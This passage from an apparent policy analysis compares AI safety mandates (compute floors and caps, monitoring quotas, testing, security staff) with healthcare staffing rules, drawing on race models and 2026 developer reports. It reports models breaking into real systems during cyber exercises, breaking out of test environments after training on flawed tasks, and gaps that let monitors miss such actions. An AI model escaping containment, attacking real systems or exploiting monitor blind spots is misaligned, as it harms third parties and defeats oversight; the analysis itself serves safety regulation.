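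The model is weaker on the productivity of safety research. Gan set the rate of learning so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the risk from 75 to 40 percent, a number adapted from the AI Futures Project's judgement about a different policy. If the pause would cut it only to 50 percent, the constant share would leave a risk of 62.9 percent instead of 57.7. A more severe test keeps the underlying danger the same but makes safety research a quarter as productive. The risk at full speed is then 97.9 percent, and a 14.5 percent safety share lowers it to 96.8 percent. No measurement of real safety research rules out either case.

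Learning in the model also depends on the share of compute that safety receives, not the amount. Compute grows eightfold in 18 months, so a 5 percent share provides eight times as much processing at the end as at the start, yet it adds the same knowledge each month. This is hard to believe if some experiments need very large models. Gan also tries a version in which the part of learning that uses compute grows with the square root of the developer's total compute. The risk at full speed is then 59.2 percent, and a 14.5 percent safety share lowers it to 35.2 percent. There is less reason to use the compute early in this version, because safety research also gains from the growing number of chips.

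Gan also assumes that the danger ends with the takeoff period, perhaps because an expert-level AI that is still under control could help align its successors. If using such a system remained as dangerous as it was at the end of the period, a catastrophe would be almost certain with or without the larger safety share.

### Developers in a race

The simplification that matters most for a law is that the model has only one developer, which obeys the regulator. A companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), adds competition. Three developers each choose what share of their compute to give capability research. Finishing sooner improves a developer's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any of them ruins all three. Gan sets the strength of the competition so that each developer gives capability research 50 percent of its compute when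 there is no rule. The pace equation then gives the length of the period under the other rules below.

| Rule | Capability research | Length of the period | Catastrophe risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| All three give safety at least 25% | 75% | 16 months | 54% |
| All three limit capability research to 10% | 10% | 28 months | 52% |
| All three limit capability research to 5% | 5% | 33 months | 40% |
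| Only one limits capability research to 5% | 5% at one, 44% at the others | 33 months at one, 19 at the others | 65% |

The safety floor makes the developers go faster, because more safety research makes speed less dangerous. If they had kept capability research at 50 percent, the floor would have lowered the risk to about 46 percent. The extra speed cancels just over a quarter of that reduction.

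The model probably overstates this problem, because its developers earn nothing from customers during the race and so give them no compute under the floor. Real companies need that revenue. The direction of the effect is still plausible, and it supports pairing a safety floor with a limit on capability research.

In this model, limits on capability research lower the risk more, even when safety stays at 5 percent, but they cause a much longer delay. The 5 percent limit adds 15 months, more than the year or so that the AI Futures Project thinks China would need to catch up. If the delay cannot exceed 12 months, the best common limit is 7.7 percent, and the risk is 47 percent.

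Other economists also find that competition shifts effort from safety to speed. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides its resources between safety and speed, and the share it devotes to speed rises with the number of firms. Beyond a critical number, firms keep racing even though they expect the technology to do more harm than good, because a catastrophe caused by a rival would hurt them anyway.

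Developers in that model spend no compute on serving customers, so any increase in safety's share has to reduce the share spent on speed. A minimum share would therefore work better there than in Gan's race. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that when there are few firms, cutting their total resources makes a catastrophe more likely, because each firm would have put part of the lost resources into safety. A safety share avoids this danger because it changes how a developer divides its compute without reducing the total.

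The two models give different results for what one careful company can achieve. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the university's summary of the work by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, rivals should slow down if a company can convincingly commit to more caution. In Gan's race they slow down only a little, and one developer's restraint achieves 28 percent of what the same limit would achieve if applied to all three developers. How much rivals slow down depends on how large the prize is compared with what a company would have without winning it, which nobody knows. Neither model gives much reason to rely on voluntary shares.

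Customers, however, may push developers toward greater safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models companies that build products on an AI developer's system and bear costs when it is unsafe. In the model, these companies will pay more for a safer system, and competition among them generally leads the developer to invest more in safety. This incentive should be strong for failures that cost customers money and weaker for a catastrophe whose harm falls on everyone.

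Faster safety research may not end a race either. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that choose how fast to advance while the level of capability that is safe rises steadily. Even if that level rises almost as fast as the firms can advance, each may still race because it expects the other to.

The risk also depends on how quickly firms learn that a rival has stopped. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that would each prefer to stop if the other did. The race ends at a predictable point if each firm can see immediately that the other has stopped, but both may continue until disaster if they find out very slowly. This is an argument for frequent audited reports on compute. Faster information does not always help, though, because firms that only partly trust each other may each wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping themselves.

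## Which required inputs would track risk at AI developers

The economic models assume that a developer with a larger safety share does more safety work. The healthcare mandates and OpenAI's pledge give reason to doubt that. The table compares the mandates and the pledge by whether the input rose, whether results improved, what firms substituted or relabelled, and who checked.

| Case | Did the input rise? | Did results improve? | Substitution or relabelling | Who checked |
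|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse ratios, California | Yes, mostly at hospitals below the minimum | Shorter stays after heart attacks, no clear fall in deaths | Cheaper and younger nurses, fewer beds | Inspectors, mainly after complaints |
| Nurse ratios, Queensland | Yes, by almost one patient per nurse | Fewer deaths, partly because of the ratios | Not studied | Hospitals reported every shift |
| Intensive care limits, Massachusetts | Barely | No detectable change | Not studied | Hospitals scored their own patients' needs |
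| State minimums for nursing homes | Yes, often by about 5% | Mixed, mostly small | Aides in place of registered nurses, fewer cleaners | Inspectors, later payroll records |
| Spending share for health insurers | Yes, by about 7 points where it was low | Premiums hardly fell | Higher claims, little relabelling | Regulators, using financial reports |
| Spending share for New York nursing homes | Unknown | Unknown | Accountants advised moving costs between departments | The state, years late |
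| Duty to calculate staffing, Wales | Nurse posts rose, then fell below their old level | Not shown | Many more support workers | Health boards, with some government monitoring |
| OpenAI's 20% pledge | Far less than 20% for the main team, by most accounts | Unknown | A wider definition of safety | Nobody outside the company |

Firms mostly increased the required input when they had been providing less than the minimum. The benefits were less clear. McHugh and colleagues found fewer deaths in Queensland, but Cook and colleagues found no detectable effect in California.

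### Nurses and safety researchers

The evidence on how firms respond to a minimum probably applies to AI, because a manager who can meet a minimum with a cheaper worker or a new label has the same reason to do so in any industry. The evidence on the benefits of a minimum is much less transferable.

Nurses work directly with patients, who are easy to count, and the harm from having too few nurses shows within weeks. Researchers studying Queensland's nurse ratios could count deaths within 30 days of admission and had a result two years after the ratios began. AI safety researchers produce knowledge that may prevent harm years later, in models that don't exist yet, or may turn out to be wrong. The worst AI harms would be rare and might come without warning, so a regulator could require a 25 percent share, see no such harm for ten years, and still not know whether the rule had helped.

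The amount of safety research a developer needs also doesn't rise in proportion to its activity, because knowledge can be reused. Ten hospital wards need about ten times as many nurses as one, but a method for detecting deception in one model may work on ten.

A workload ratio suits some safety work much better than it suits research. Staff and AI monitors check what agents do, look for flaws in training tasks and test models before release. This work grows with the number of agents, tasks and releases, much as nursing grows with the number of patients, and in both a failure can become obvious within days.

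### Five tests

The cases suggest five conditions that a useful mandate should meet.

- The minimum binds. Massachusetts limited intensive care nurses to two patients when they already averaged fewer than 1.4.
- More of the input causes more safety. Extra nurses can plausibly save lives, but Californian hospitals added them without a clear fall in deaths.
- An outsider can count the input. Any Californian nurse can count the patients on a ward, whereas New York's auditors have to work out which department used the office supplies.
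- Evasion costs more than compliance. Martello and Lee showed how a New York nursing home could close an $863,308 shortfall by changing its accounts.
- The supply exists, or will by the deadline. When Arkansas raised its nursing home minimum, Park found that only 4 percent of homes met it.

### Compute floors and caps

The most prominent AI proposal is a floor on the share of research compute used for safety. Suppose a developer has 100 units of research compute and uses 5 for safety. A 25 percent floor requires it to move another 20 to safety, but if it meets 8 of those by relabelling capability projects, safety research gains only 12.

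| Units of research compute | Before the floor | Reported under the floor | Actual split | Actual split after total compute doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 5 | 25 | 17 | 34 |
| Capability | 95 | 75 | 83 | 166 |

The developer reports full compliance throughout, yet its capability research ends up using 75 percent more compute than before the rule. If research speed is proportional to the square root of compute, as Gan assumes, the initial cut from 95 units to 83 slows capability research by only about 6.5 percent. If compute also doubles every six months, capability research returns to 95 units of compute in about five weeks.

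The floor still has an effect, because without it the developer would have had 190 units of capability research and only 10 of safety research after the doubling. But a share floor alone has not slowed capability research below its original level. To hold capability research at 83 units after the doubling, the developer would have to give the other 117 units, or 58.5 percent, to real safety work.

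A regulator could hold capability research at 83 units directly by capping it at a fixed amount of compute rather than a percentage. The developer could use its remaining compute to serve customers, so a cap does not depend on a supply of safety researchers. The developer could still mislabel capability work or do it on outside chips, and auditors inside the company would have to look for both. A cap also creates no safety knowledge, so its benefit depends on what researchers and governments do with the extra time.

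### Staff and budget shares

AI agents make headcount a poor measure of either kind of research. Claude writes a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic merges into its production software, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The company says AI has made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast.

If a developer has 100 safety staff among 1,000 employees and replaces 500 of the others with AI agents, the safety share of its staff rises from 10 to 20 percent without the developer hiring anyone, relabeling staff or setting up a separate company. The agents may do more capability research than the 500 people did. Headcount can also understate safety work, because a small safety team can run agents too.

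Compute is a better measure of how much work agents do than counting each agent as an employee, because a developer can split one agent's work among ten or run one agent ten times as fast.

A budget share would at least include the cost of running agents. Where chips make up most of the research budget, it would work much like a compute share, except that a developer could also inflate its safety spending by overpaying a related company for safety services. Its advantage over a compute share is that it can cover outside evaluators and security equipment as well as experiments.

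### Monitoring AI agents

Developers often use one AI model to monitor another and have people review the cases it flags. A regulator could require a developer to monitor a set share of its AI agents' actions and to have people review a set number of cases per million actions.

Such a rule could have required more of Anthropic than it was doing in mid-2026. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the company's report of the same name, describes how Anthropic monitored its internal traffic. A monitor that read both prompts and answers checked 25 percent of high-impact actions by common coding agents, 0.2 percent of other traffic in which models used tools, and about 0.02 percent of the rest. A weaker monitor covered some of the traffic in full. People reviewed about 50 cases a week. The cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its risk rating all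 occurred in traffic sampled at 0.2 percent.

More monitoring seems feasible. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) that it had extended monitoring to most of its other internal agents. Monitoring can also need little computing power. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes asking Claude to assess each conversation right after it responds, which takes a short instruction and a few words of output. This caught 78 percent of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94 percent of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1 percent. Those figures don't count any harm that both systems missed.

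A filter that wrongly flags only 1 percent of harmless conversations would produce 10,000 false alarms per million, which can be more than staff can review. If they could review only 50, a second filter would have to discard 99.5 percent of the alarms, and it would probably discard some real cases too.

The amount of monitoring is a poor guide to how much it catches. Anthropic tested one of its monitors on three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity exercises. The monitor flagged about half of the model's actions in one attack but 1 percent in another, where the model's written reasoning led it to treat the targets as simulated. When the researchers removed that reasoning, the monitor flagged about half of those actions too, without checking any more actions than before.

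In experiments by METR, detection also depended on how strong the monitoring model was relative to the agent. A developer could meet a rule on the volume of monitoring by assigning an old, weak model to watch its newest one. This problem may grow. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*).

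A monitoring rule should require a minimum catch rate as well as broad coverage. Outsiders could measure the catch rate by planting harmful actions among ordinary ones and counting how many the monitor flags. A small team might be able to find serious faults. In early 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which the company has since fixed.

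Planted tests would also reveal when a safeguard was off. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against bioweapons did not run on traffic from contractors who rated its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* calls this the most serious disclosure in the company's report. The setting that disabled the filters also disabled the record of their alarms, so a regulator relying on that record would have seen nothing wrong. A planted request from a contractor's account would have exposed the gap. Anthropic later searched the conversations it had kept and found no evidence of concerning misuse.

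The outsiders would need more access than they have usually had. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* using only the company's internal report, and Anthropic could veto publication, although it redacted nothing. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, written on behalf of Apollo Research, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) propose that evaluators work inside a developer and check whether its monitors cover every internal use and would detect an agent running without permission.

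### Human review

Reviewing transcripts after the fact can take a lot of work and find few incidents. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity exercises and found three incidents. After gathering transcripts to share with METR, it noticed a set that the first search had missed and found a fourth. It then scanned 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This turned up the same four incidents and no others as severe. Under a quota on transcripts checked, all 481 million would have counted, although 98 percent of them were only searched for things like web addresses.

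Checking the tasks that models train on may prevent more harm. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success. If it can earn a reward by cheating, it may learn to cheat elsewhere. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing these tasks faster than it could check them. In April it froze changes for about a month, flagged more than 10 percent of the tasks for faults, and reinstated them only after repairs.

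Anthropic trained a model on 80 sets of flawed tasks to see how they would affect it. In simulations, the model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. It had not behaved as badly before the training. This is good evidence that checking training tasks carefully reduces dangerous behaviour, though Anthropic ran the experiment itself and used far more flawed tasks than a normal training run would contain.

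A workload ratio would suit this kind of checking. If the law required developers to check every training task before use, a developer that doubled its output of tasks would have to double its checking or slow down. Californian hospitals had a similar choice and cut beds. But a ratio wouldn't measure the quality of the checks. Some of Anthropic's reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, and each dismissal would have counted as a completed review under a quota.

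### Testing before release

Anthropic's tests before release did not show that its models would behave as badly as they did in the four incidents. None of the tests combined a task that had no permitted solution with mixed signs of whether the setting was real. When the company built such a test, Claude Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 percent of 150 runs. At that rate, two runs would reveal the problem about 97 percent of the time, whereas thousands of runs of the older tests had failed to reveal it. The rate in ordinary use is probably lower, because the test was designed to provoke harmful behaviour.

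A minimum number of test hours or runs would be a weak rule. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) says that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it", and a developer could fill a quota by repeating easy tests that its model already passes.

More testing can even cause harm. In July 2026, UK AISI ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models that had internet access. In ten of the runs, agents acted against real targets. UK AISI paused its highest-risk tests until it had tightened internet access and begun to monitor runs live (UK AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). A useful law would specify which dangers developers must test for and how they must contain the tests. It would also let outside evaluators add tests that developers have not seen.

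### Security staff

Security protects against model theft and against models that try to break out. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, about 5 percent of its roughly 3,000 employees that May. It cut the number of accounts with standing access to models and customer data and blocked outbound traffic from its computing clusters by default. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

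This shows that a developer can find security staff quickly when it wants to. But the criteria are a better basis for a law than the 150 transfers, because an inspector can check whether a cluster blocks outbound traffic. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says the company's protections are not meant to stop nation states with the most advanced methods, and Anthropic thinks no leading developer could stop them. Hiring another 150 people might not be enough to change that.

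### Ranking the candidates

The table lists the inputs from most to least promising. The ratings are judgements, and several depend on the level the regulator requires.

| Required input | Would it bind? | Does more of it cause more safety? | Can outsiders count it? | Is evasion hard? | Is there enough supply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring and human review per unit of AI activity | Yes, in places | Yes, if the monitors are good | Yes, with planted tests | Fairly | AI monitors yes, skilled reviewers less so |
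| Cap on capability compute | Yes, at 15–20% | Through delay | With auditors inside | Fairly | None needed |
| Testing per release | Unclear | Only with the right tests | Yes | No, if runs are what counts | Limited |
| Safety research compute | Yes, at 25% | Probably, but nobody has measured it | Only with a clear definition or publication | No, unless developers must publish | Chips yes, researchers doubtful |
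| Security staff | Unclear | Depends on the controls they build | Yes | No | Yes, through transfers |
| Safety share of the budget | Probably, at a third | Weakly | With detailed accounts | No | Money yes, researchers doubtful |
| Safety share of staff | Probably, at 20% | Less as agents do more | Yes | No | Doubtful |

Monitoring ranks first because it grows with the activity that creates the risk and because outsiders can test whether it works. It is much less reliable against a model capable enough to deceive its monitors. A cap on the computing power used to make models more capable protects better against that danger because it delays such models, and it should rank first for a government that mainly wants to slow AI development.

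### The argument over a crude floor

Supporters of a simple safety floor can concede all its faults and still favour it. In the 100-unit example, the developer relabels two-fifths of the compute it was supposed to move, but its safety research still more than triples, from 5 units to 17. A floor would also have given OpenAI's Superalignment team a legal argument for the chips that managers refused it. The AI Futures Project points out that bribing officials to overlook a breach is easier to catch under a percentage requirement than under a rule that depends on an assessor's judgement. It also sees early trials as a way for governments and companies to learn how to enforce stricter limits later. California's nurse-to-patient ratios raised staffing even though they were also crude.

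Opponents can reply that a research floor would not have fixed the most visible failures of 2026. A cybersecurity exercise had an open internet connection, monitors covered a tiny fraction of some traffic, and checks on training tasks fell behind. A developer could devote 25 percent of its compute to safety research without fixing any of these problems, and might even cut monitoring to reach that share. It could also advertise the share while its capability research grew. Choosing a number now might also write the wrong practice into law. UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says AI progress has outpaced several practices for managing risk. The institute wants to help developers establish better ones and does not seek to mandate requirements.

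That is a strong argument against relying on a research floor, but research still matters. Anthropic learned from an experiment how much damage flawed training tasks can do, and developers will need more such research as their models become harder to monitor. Pairing a low research floor with a monitoring rule would answer much of the objection, because a developer could not then cut monitoring to meet the floor.
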